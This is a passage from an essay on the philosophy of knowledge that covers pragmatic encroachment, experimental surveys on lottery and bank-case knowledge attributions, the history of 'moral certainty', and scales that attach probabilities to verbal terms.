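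This explains the contrast between the lottery and the historian's book. It works less well after the draw, when the player could improve her position by reading the newspaper. She then meets Baumann's condition, but until she reads the newspaper she still doesn't seem to know that she has lost. Baumann also has to give up closure in strict contexts, where Stewart knows that he will never be a multi-millionaire but doesn't know that he will lose.

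All contextualists have to accept that competent speakers misunderstand the common word "know". If one person said "Paul knows" and another said "Paul doesn't know", few people would say that both could be right. Cohen grants that speakers misunderstand the word and holds that they don't notice when the standard for knowing changes.

### Acting on what you know

Stanley (2005) argued that what a person knows depends partly on how much is at stake for her. Defenders of this view, called pragmatic encroachment, don't think that "know" changes its meaning between conversations. Fantl and McGrath, in *On Pragmatic Encroachment in Epistemology*, base a similar view on the condition that a person knows that p only if it is rational for her to act as if p. In terms of expected value, whatever would be best for her to do assuming p must also be best given the actual probabilities. So the chance that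 p is false must be too small to affect what she should do.

Fantl and McGrath support the condition with the way people use "know" to defend and criticise actions. Someone who drives home without buying yams for Thanksgiving dinner says, "I know we have them at home." A father whose daughter has missed work to make sure his air conditioner is on tells her, "You knew I would turn it on." Such remarks are good defences or criticisms only if knowing something makes it rational to act on it. Fantl and McGrath also argue from closure. If you know that p, and know that one act is best if p is true, you can come to know by deduction that it is the best act. It would then be strange if doing it were irrational.

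Littlejohn's *Small Stakes Give You the Blues* illustrates the role of stakes with the following example, though the figures here are invented. Agnes wants to spend a pleasant afternoon in Boston. A woman on the platform assures her that the train goes there, and Agatha, who has a vital meeting in Boston, overhears. For both, the probability that the train goes to Boston is 0.999. Either could make certain by asking at the information desk, but the time and trouble would count as a loss of 1.

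| | Cost of taking the wrong train | Expected loss from boarding without checking | Cost of checking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agnes | 100 | 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 | 1 | Board |
| Agatha | 10,000 | 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 | 1 | Check |

If the train goes to Boston, checking is a waste of effort and both should board at once. Agnes should in fact do so, and the small chance of error makes no difference to her. Agatha should check, so by Fantl and McGrath's condition she doesn't know where the train is going, although Agnes can know this on the same evidence.

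Checking is worthwhile when the probability of error multiplied by the loss is greater than the cost of checking. So boarding without checking is rational only if the probability of being right is at least 1 − (cost of checking / loss), which is 0.99 for Agnes and 0.9999 for Agatha. This gives the threshold view a principled threshold, but it changes with a person's situation. Meeting the threshold is also only a necessary condition for knowledge, and it doesn't explain why Ines knows that she has lost but the lottery player doesn't.

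The condition makes the stakes matter only if fallibilism is true. If knowledge required a probability of 1, the expected loss from relying on what one knows would be 0, however much was at stake. Climenhaga used a similar idea about action to argue that Maria knows that Napoleon lost only if she is certain of it, since otherwise some bet on it would be too risky. According to Littlejohn's *Knowledge in an Uncertain World*, a review of Fantl and McGrath's 2009 book, they answer such arguments by saying that Maria can know it now but would lose her knowledge if somebody offered her the bet. Littlejohn thinks this will satisfy only people who already believe that a change in the stakes can destroy knowledge.

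### Losing knowledge without losing evidence

Suppose Agatha gets a call on the platform and learns that her meeting is off. Taking the wrong train would now be no worse for her than for Agnes, so the condition doesn't stop her from knowing that the train goes to Boston. If she learns in a second call that the meeting is on after all, she loses that knowledge, although neither call gave her any information about the train. In a comic example from Littlejohn's review, somebody asks whether Ben knows where Audrey is. The answer is that he probably does if you want to have coffee with her, but that it is less likely if you need to save her from ninjas.

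Raising the price of checking has an even odder effect. If the information desk starts charging 20 for an answer, Agatha's expected loss of 10 from boarding is less than the price of asking, so she should board. The condition then no longer prevents her from knowing, although she would lose just as much as before by taking the wrong train. Anderson and Hawthorne (2019), in *Knowledge, practical adequacy and stakes*, conclude that two ideas behind pragmatic encroachment don't fit together. One is that what a person knows must be good enough to act on, and the other is that higher stakes make knowing harder. In one of their examples, a man would come to know that his bank is open on Saturday by learning that his son's birthday party is on Friday, because he now has more to lose by queuing on Friday.

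In *Clarifying Pragmatic Encroachment* (2019), Fantl and McGrath reply that they never claimed that higher stakes always make knowing harder, only that a change in the stakes sometimes affects whether a person knows something. They also now prefer the condition that whatever a person knows is well enough supported to be one of her reasons for acting. If Agatha boards only because asking is too expensive, she isn't relying on the train going to Boston and can't stop worrying about whether it will, so the charge for asking doesn't give her knowledge.

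They accept that she can regain knowledge when somebody cancels the meeting, and admit that this is counterintuitive. But they argue that such intuitions are unreliable, because similar cases seem odd on any theory. Suppose you know that a politician is honest, then read leaked emails suggesting otherwise, then learn that the emails are forgeries. It can seem too quick to say that you know again, although you do. This comparison helps them only a little, because the forged emails and their exposure both bear on whether the politician is honest. Critics find the train case strange because the cancelled meeting has no bearing on where the train is going.

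Littlejohn adds that tiny stakes also cause trouble. When checking is free, the formula above gives a threshold of 1, however small the loss. In his example, a woman very slightly prefers a good martini to a glass of wine, and likes a bad martini exactly as much as the wine. A long run of bad martinis has convinced her that the bartender is bad. By Fantl and McGrath's condition, if she knows this, she may treat the two drinks as equally good choices. But while there is any chance of a good martini, ordering one is very slightly better, so she doesn't know that the bartender is bad, however many bad martinis he has made.

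They could weaken the condition to require only that at least one of the acts that are best if p is true also be best in fact. Ordering a martini meets this requirement. But then knowing that the bartender is bad would no longer entitle her to order the wine, and the reason for having the condition was the idea that knowledge entitles people to act.

The alternative is to reject the condition that knowledge sets the standard for reasoning about what to do. Brown (2008) argues against it in *Subject-Sensitive Invariantism and the Knowledge Norm for Practical Reasoning*. Hill and Schechter's example of Jill, who knows that Jack is not in New York but wouldn't stake her children's lives on it, supports the same conclusion. On this view, Agatha can know where the train is going and still have a good reason to ask.

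### Do ordinary judgments follow the stakes?

Much of the appeal of both theories comes from a pair of stories by DeRose, a contextualist. In both, he and his wife find long queues at their bank on a Friday. He was there on a Saturday two weeks earlier, and it was open. In the first story, little depends on when they deposit their pay, and he says he knows the bank will be open tomorrow. In the second, an important cheque will bounce if they don't deposit the money before Monday. When his wife asks whether he knows, he says no and goes in to make sure, though he is as confident as in the first story. Many philosophers think he speaks truly both times.

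Experiments have given these judgments little support. Buckwalter and Schaffer (2015), in *Knowledge, Stakes, and Mistakes*, describe early studies that cast doubt on whether the stakes have any effect, and later ones that seemed to find one. In one of these later studies, Ángel Pinillos asked how many times a student has to proofread an essay before he knows that it has no typos. The median answer was two when little depended on the essay and five when a lot did. But Buckwalter and Schaffer found a similar difference when they replaced "knows" with "believes", "guesses" or "hopes", so the stakes seem to have affected how people understood "has to" rather than "knows".

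Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Advances in Experimental Epistemology* discusses work in which Pinillos and Shawn Simpson compared a mistake that could let somebody hijack a plane with one that would leave a man without a first-class seat. People required more evidence for knowledge when the stakes were higher. Chandra Sripada and Jason Stanley ran a study about a diner with a nut allergy whose food might have contained nuts. The stakes changed people's ratings by less than one point on a seven-point scale, and the average answers were close to neutral in both the high-stakes and low-stakes versions.

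*Nothing at Stake in Knowledge*, by Rose, Machery and colleagues, reports the largest test, with answers from 4,504 people at 19 sites in 15 countries, in 14 languages. Each participant read one version of the bank story. In both versions, the wife says that the bank may be closed on Saturday, her husband, Bob, answers that he knows it will be open because he was there two weeks ago, and participants learn that it will in fact be open. Participants first said whether it was very important to deposit the money, and the researchers analysed the answers of the 3,530 who got this right.

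When Rose and colleagues asked whether Bob's statement "I know the bank will be open" was true, 85 per cent of participants said yes if the stakes were low and 82 per cent if they were high. Some participants might merely have been adopting Bob's point of view, so the researchers also asked whether he knows or only thinks he knows. On this question, 63 per cent chose "knows" when the stakes were low and 58 per cent when they were high. The differences were statistically significant but below the conventional threshold for a small effect. The wording of the question mattered far more than the stakes. The effect of stakes was significant only in Spain, the United Kingdom and Japan on the first question, and only in Germany and the United States on the stricter one.

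These results count against both theories, but more strongly against pragmatic encroachment. On contextualism, the truth of Bob's statement depends on his own conversation, so the first question is a fair test. In answering the stricter question, participants use "knows" themselves, and they have nothing at stake in either version, so a contextualist needn't expect a difference there. Pragmatic encroachment predicts a difference on both questions, because it holds that whether Bob knows depends on his own situation. The answers also fit poorly with Lewis's Rule of Attention, because Bob's wife has just mentioned the possibility that the bank will be closed, yet more than four in five participants accepted his claim to know. Blome-Tillman's amendment fits better, since Bob's reply may have persuaded participants to keep taking for granted that the bank will be open.

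Rose and colleagues accept that their findings matter only to theories that try to account for everyday talk about knowledge. Fantl and McGrath can say that their case rests on the link between knowledge and action, not on the bank stories. But they also support that link with everyday talk, such as the father's complaint to his daughter. If most people think that Bob knows the bank will be open but should still go in and check when the cheque is important, they don't accept the link. Rose and colleagues didn't ask participants whether Bob should check.

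## What do people say when a conclusion is nearly certain?

The contrast between a lottery player who has only the odds and one who has heard the result rests on a claim about what ordinary people would say. Nobody tested that claim for a long time, until the philosopher John Turri and the psychologist Ori Friedman, both at the University of Waterloo, ran the five experiments in *Winners and Losers in the Folk Epistemology of Lotteries*.

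### The odds and the news

In the first experiment, 45 people read about Lois, who turns down a lottery ticket by saying that she isn't going to buy a losing one. In the story, the ticket is in fact a loser. When asked whether Lois "knows" or "only believes" that it is a loser, 9 per cent chose "knows", although 80 per cent said her belief was justified. Nearly all of them (96 per cent) agreed that there was at least some chance that the ticket was a winner.

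In the second experiment, 143 people each read one of three stories in which a woman called Ellen correctly concludes that her ticket has lost. The stories differ in what she bases her conclusion on.

| What Ellen relies on | Said she knows | Saw some chance that she had won |
|---|---|---|
| The odds of one in ten million | 20% | 88% |
| A newscast, and the one-in-ten-million chance that a newscaster misreports the number | 66% | 90% |
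| A newscast alone | 80% | 39% |

The participants in the middle row had just read about the misreporting rate, and nine in ten of them saw some chance that Ellen had won, but two-thirds still said she knew that she had lost. Their answers are therefore hard to explain by saying that people forget about misprints, as a defender of lottery knowledge could say in the case of Ines and the village paper.

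This doesn't yet refute the threshold view, because the newscast gives Ellen evidence beyond the odds. One way to test the view is to lengthen the odds without adding a newscast.

### Longer odds

For the second of two surveys in *Lottery judgments*, Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2018) recruited 500 people and kept the answers of 437. The survey describes Harry, who correctly believes, based only on the odds, that his ticket has lost. One group began with a local raffle, and another with a "Universal Lottery" in which his chance of winning was 1 in 10⁸⁰, a number close to estimates of how many atoms the observable universe contains.

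| Harry's chance of having won | Said his belief is justified | Said he knows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 82% | 14% |
| 1 in 10⁸⁰ | 97% | 17% |

Ebert and colleagues expected longer odds to change people's answers about knowledge, as had seemed to happen with their own students, but the odds affected only the answers about justification. If people ascribed knowledge whenever a probability passed some threshold, far more of them should have said that Harry knows in the Universal Lottery, where he is less likely to be wrong than anyone who trusts a newscaster or her own eyes. With about 80 people answering each version, the survey could have missed a real rise of up to about 14 percentage points, but even with that rise most people would have denied that Harry knows.

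The answers about justification are awkward for Martin Smith, one of the three researchers, whose normic theory implies that Harry isn't justified in believing that he has lost. In the first survey, where Harry's chance of winning was one in 14 million, 83 per cent of participants called this belief justified on the odds alone, and 96 per cent did so when he had heard the winning numbers on the news. Some philosophers have suggested that people confuse "it has lost" with "it has very probably lost". To test this, the researchers asked one group first about Harry, who believes that the ticket has very probably lost, and then about Jennifer, who believes that it has lost. Nearly everyone called Harry's belief justified, but 82 per cent said the same of Jennifer's, about as many as in the group that had not seen the contrast.

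Nagel (2018), in *The Psychological Dimension of the Lottery Paradox*, warns against deciding the question by what most participants say. They may have taken "justified" to mean that the belief was sensible to act on, whether or not the evidence was good enough. "Think" and "believe" also vary in meaning in everyday speech. "I think this ticket will lose" usually marks a guess when the stress is on "think", but with the stress on "I" it sounds like a firm opinion that the speaker would need some private information to hold.

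### The blue bus

The psychologist Gary Wells found a similar pattern in 1992, in judgments about a lawsuit. A bus has run over a dog, and the owner sues the Blue Bus Company, but nobody saw the colour of the bus. As Turri (2016) recounts in *Knowledge Attributions and Lottery Cases*, some mock jurors learned that the Blue Bus Company ran 80 per cent of the buses in town and the Grey Bus Company ran the rest. Others learned that a weigh-station attendant had logged a blue bus shortly before the accident, and that such entries were correct 80 per cent of the time. Both groups put the probability that a blue bus killed the dog at about 80 per cent, but only those who heard about the log tended to find the company liable.

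Wells's explanation concerned what would follow if the company were innocent. If a grey bus killed the dog, the attendant's entry was wrong, but the figures about the town's buses are still right. Smith's theory makes a similar distinction, since a false entry would need explaining and a grey bus would not. *The Effects of Low versus High Cognitive Load on Judgments of Probability* (Tripp, 2010) reports that later experiments in *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence* (Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé, 1999) disproved Wells's explanation. The experiments gave more support to the idea that jurors hesitate when they can easily imagine that the other company was responsible, although measures of what jurors imagined accounted for only part of the effect.

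Unlike judgments about knowledge, verdicts do change as the probability rises. Ebert and colleagues cite a follow-up in which 30 per cent of mock jurors found a defendant liable when bare statistics made liability 80 per cent likely, and 63 per cent did when it was 99.9 per cent likely.

### All tickets, or this one

Psychologists call figures about a whole population "outside" information and evidence about the particular case "inside" information. Friedman and Turri, in *Is Probabilistic Evidence a Source of Knowledge?*, tested whether this difference affects judgments about knowledge when the probability stays the same. In one pair of stories, a device tells Luigi there is only a one-in-ten-million chance that his soil is "terragenic". The device has either tested his soil or looked up the figure for the region. Three other pairs used a probability of 99 per cent. The table shows how many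 participants said that the character knows.

| What the character concludes | From figures about the group | From evidence about the item |
|---|---|---|
| Luigi's soil is not terragenic | 27% | 48% |
| A spider plant contains a certain chemical | 49% | 68% |
| A French beret contains certain fibres | 42% | 61% |
| An ancient bowl is Minoan | 52% | 46% |

The bowl is the exception. Friedman and Turri suggest that its story was too vague, because it left out what had led the experts to their figure.

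Turri's own experiment, with 209 people, applied the idea to lottery tickets. In one version, Janice does research showing that 99 per cent of all tickets lose. In the other, she analyses her ticket's numbers and finds that they are 99 per cent likely to lose. Participants rated how far they agreed that she knows her ticket is a loser, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 3.2 for the general research and 4.6 for the analysis of her numbers, although both groups gave the ticket a 98 per cent chance of losing. In a fair lottery, every set of numbers is equally likely to lose, so Janice should not have learned anything special about her ticket by analysing its numbers. Participants may have supposed that she had discovered something about the draw.

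Inside information is also hard to define. In another version of the bus case, which Tripp reproduces, an investigator compares the tyre tracks at the scene with every bus in the county. The tracks match eight of the ten blue buses and two of the ten grey ones. They came from the bus that hit the dog, yet mock jurors are less willing to find the company liable on this evidence than on the attendant's log.

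### Why do people deny that the ticket holder knows?

Turri and Friedman tested several explanations. One is that people think her belief is unjustified, but the answers about Lois contradict this. Ebert and colleagues doubt that anybody ever accepted this explanation, since philosophers such as Nelkin argue that the belief is unjustified partly *because* it can't be knowledge.

Another explanation is that people see a chance of error and think it excludes knowledge. The newscast results are evidence against this, and so is a zebra experiment by Friedman and Turri. In its story, Abigail's son points to a striped animal and says that it might be a painted mule. She correctly answers that it is a real zebra. When the story was set at a zoo, 78 per cent of participants said that she knew this, although 71 per cent accepted that there had been some chance of a mule. When Friedman and Turri moved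 the story to a farmer's field, 73 per cent still said that Abigail knew, although Vogel had thought it much less clear that a driver who saw such an animal on a ranch would know it was a zebra. By comparison, 11 per cent said that someone who believed a lottery ticket was a loser knew it.

Gilbert Harman's explanation is that the odds have no connection with the fact that makes the belief true. A newscaster announces a number because it won, but the odds are not what they are because Ellen lost. To test this, the researchers gave Ellen a report that the Mafia had rigged the lottery, leaving outsiders a one-in-ten-million chance. The results conflict:

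- In the first study, 14 per cent said that Ellen knew she had lost, fewer than the 27 per cent who said so in an ordinary lottery.
- In a later study, every participant read about the rigging. When Ellen relied on the rigging itself, 35 per cent said that she knew, against 14 per cent when she relied on the odds it produced.
- Ebert and colleagues found a rise from 16 per cent to 24 per cent when they added a rigged draw to Harry's story.

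Harman may be partly right, but even in the most favourable of these results about two-thirds of people denied that Ellen knew.

Habit may also play a part, since people are used to saying "you never know" about lotteries. Turri and Friedman told 242 people about a character, Abigail, and a ten-dollar bill whose serial number was 99.999999 per cent certain not to match that week's winning lottery number or, in another version, Barack Obama's phone number. When Abigail concluded that it wasn't the winning number, 50 per cent said she knew this, and when she concluded that it wasn't Obama's number, 63 per cent did. The difference only just reached statistical significance, and a second experiment with 200 people found a similar difference. The 63 per cent matters more than the gap because it shows that many people will attribute knowledge on statistical grounds alone when the subject is not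 a lottery.

Nagel's explanation is that thinking about the odds changes how people reason. In 2018, people asked who the Pope was would answer "Francis" at once, from memory. If they first thought about death rates for men his age, which implied a chance of roughly one in 120,000 that he had died in the last hour, they would look for an argument that he was still alive, fail to find one, and feel that they didn't know. A lottery story that quotes the odds invites this kind of thinking from the start. This could also be why fewer people said that Ellen knew when the story mentioned the newscaster's error rate, although that drop, from 80 to 66 per cent, may be due to chance.

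Turri suggests that some people doubt that the ticket has lost. His story, unlike the earlier ones, didn't say whether it had. Participants who read that 99 per cent of all tickets lose gave Janice's a 98 per cent chance of losing, but their average agreement with "It's true that Janice's lottery ticket is a loser" was only 3.6 out of 7. So people can think something almost certain and still decline to call it true. Such doubt can't be why people denied that Lois and Ellen knew, since in those stories the ticket had lost.

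No single explanation fits all these results. The best-supported finding is that the kind of evidence matters independently of its strength, as theories based on safety, sensitivity or normic support would predict.

### How much can these surveys show?

Nearly all the participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Turri and Friedman paid 25 cents for about two minutes' work. The participants lived in the United States or were native English speakers, and their average age in most studies was around 30. The experiment about Lois had only 45 participants, so its result of 9 per cent is compatible with a true figure of about 4 to 21 per cent.

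Sampling error matters little for the main contrast. Across these studies, between 9 and 27 per cent of people ascribed knowledge based on the odds of an ordinary lottery, while 80 per cent or more did so after an ordinary news report. The smaller effects are less secure, since several rest on one or two short stories, and the Mafia and bowl results show that a change of wording can easily remove or reverse them. Forcing people to choose between "knows" and "only believes" may also push those who would otherwise have said "more or less" to one side. *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions* (2025), a larger study of 17 populations in 11 countries, found that high stakes made a difference only when researchers asked how much evidence someone would need to know.

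### Knowing, and knowing for certain

If knowledge required certainty, "I know for certain" would mean the same as "I know". People's use of the longer phrase doesn't show that the meanings differ, because "for certain" might only add emphasis, as "for a fact" does in "I know for a fact". A better test is whether someone can accept the shorter phrase and deny the longer one. "She knows which platform it is, but not for a fact" makes little sense, because whatever anybody knows is a fact. But "She knows which platform it is, but not for certain" can describe a traveller who remembers correctly and will still check the board. So "for certain" seems to add a requirement, either that the traveller be completely confident or that her evidence leave no room for doubt.

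An infallibilist can answer that people also say "the fridge is empty, but not completely empty", and that the first half of each sentence is loose talk. Turri's experiment makes this harder to maintain. Of the 127 participants who agreed that Janice knew, 122 put the probability of what she knew below 100 per cent, as did 29 of the 31 who agreed strongly. Turri concludes that infallibilism in any form would radically revise the ordinary idea of knowledge. That goes a little too far, because the story itself supplied the 99 per cent figure and nobody asked participants to accept "Janice knows it, but it might be false", which most people find odd. But the results do show that people often don't deny knowledge just because they can see a small chance of error.

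### Moral certainty

An older phrase, "moral certainty", meant a degree of certainty that was less than absolute but enough to act on. "Moral" here meant "to do with conduct". Aristotle had said that nobody should expect mathematical exactness in practical matters, and around 1400 the French theologian Jean Gerson used the Latin *moralis certitudo* for the assurance people need to act well without worrying about every remote doubt. Descartes, who demanded much more for knowledge in the strict sense, gave an example in his *Principles of Philosophy* (1644). People who have never been to Rome don't doubt that it is a town in Italy, although everyone who told them so could have deceived them.

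In *Ars Conjectandi* (1713), the Swiss mathematician Jacob Bernoulli offered a probability of 999/1,000 as an example of moral certainty, and suggested that magistrates should fix the figure so that all judges would use the same one. By that standard, the player who returns each ball to the urn needs 688 black draws to be morally certain that all the balls are black. Bernoulli's proposal works like a threshold view of certainty, and it avoids the trouble that lotteries cause for threshold views of knowledge, because few people would object to calling a ticket in a million-ticket lottery morally certain to lose.

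Courts used the phrase "moral certainty" differently. In a Massachusetts murder trial in 1850, Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw told the jury that a reasonable doubt remained unless they felt "an abiding conviction, to a moral certainty" of the truth of the charge. Later jurors could take this to mean a strong gut feeling that the defendant was guilty, which is only psychological certainty. In 1994 the US Supreme Court upheld two convictions from trials in which judges had used the phrase, but the justices said they did not approve of it.

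### Putting numbers on words

In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". An official asked Sherman Kent, who directed the work, what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. In a 1964 essay, he proposed fixed ranges for a few standard phrases. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, later adopted a scale of its own.

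| Kent's phrase | Probability | IPCC term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Probable | 63–87% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Chances about even | 40–60% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Probably not | 20–40% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Almost certainly not | 2–12% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |

Kent's ranges hardly overlap, and "almost certain" excludes certainty. The IPCC's ranges fit inside one another, so whatever is virtually certain is also likely. Neither scale has an entry for "known", but the IPCC lets authors state a finding as a plain fact when the evidence is overwhelming. Its 2021 report, for example, called it "unequivocal" that humans have warmed the climate. Authors can write this way without raising the probability to 100 per cent, as long as they no longer treat the question as open.

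Readers don't interpret the terms as the scale defines them. In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked Americans what probabilities they thought the IPCC meant, and their answers differed from the official ranges even when they could look the ranges up. A larger study by Budescu and others in 2014, covering 24 countries, found that people's estimates were too close to 50 per cent, so they took "very likely" to mean something less likely than the IPCC intended. Printing the range beside the term brought estimates closer to the intended values.

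People can also misjudge probabilities given as numbers. Nagel describes research on how people remember the rough sense of a probability and forget the figure, so that they remember a very small risk as no risk. In one simulated management game, players were more than twice as likely to pay $500 to insure against a 25 per cent chance of losing $1,980 as against a 0.2 per cent chance of losing $247,500, although the expected loss was $495 in each case. In a study of seat belts, some people read that going without one added a 1 in 100,000 risk of disabling injury per trip, and 10 per cent said this would change their behaviour. Others read that the added risk over a lifetime of driving was 33 per cent, and 39 per cent said it would. About 40,000 trips at the smaller risk add up to the larger one. People who round each trip's risk down to nothing will not see it accumulate, which may be one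 reason why multi-premise closure seems so obvious.
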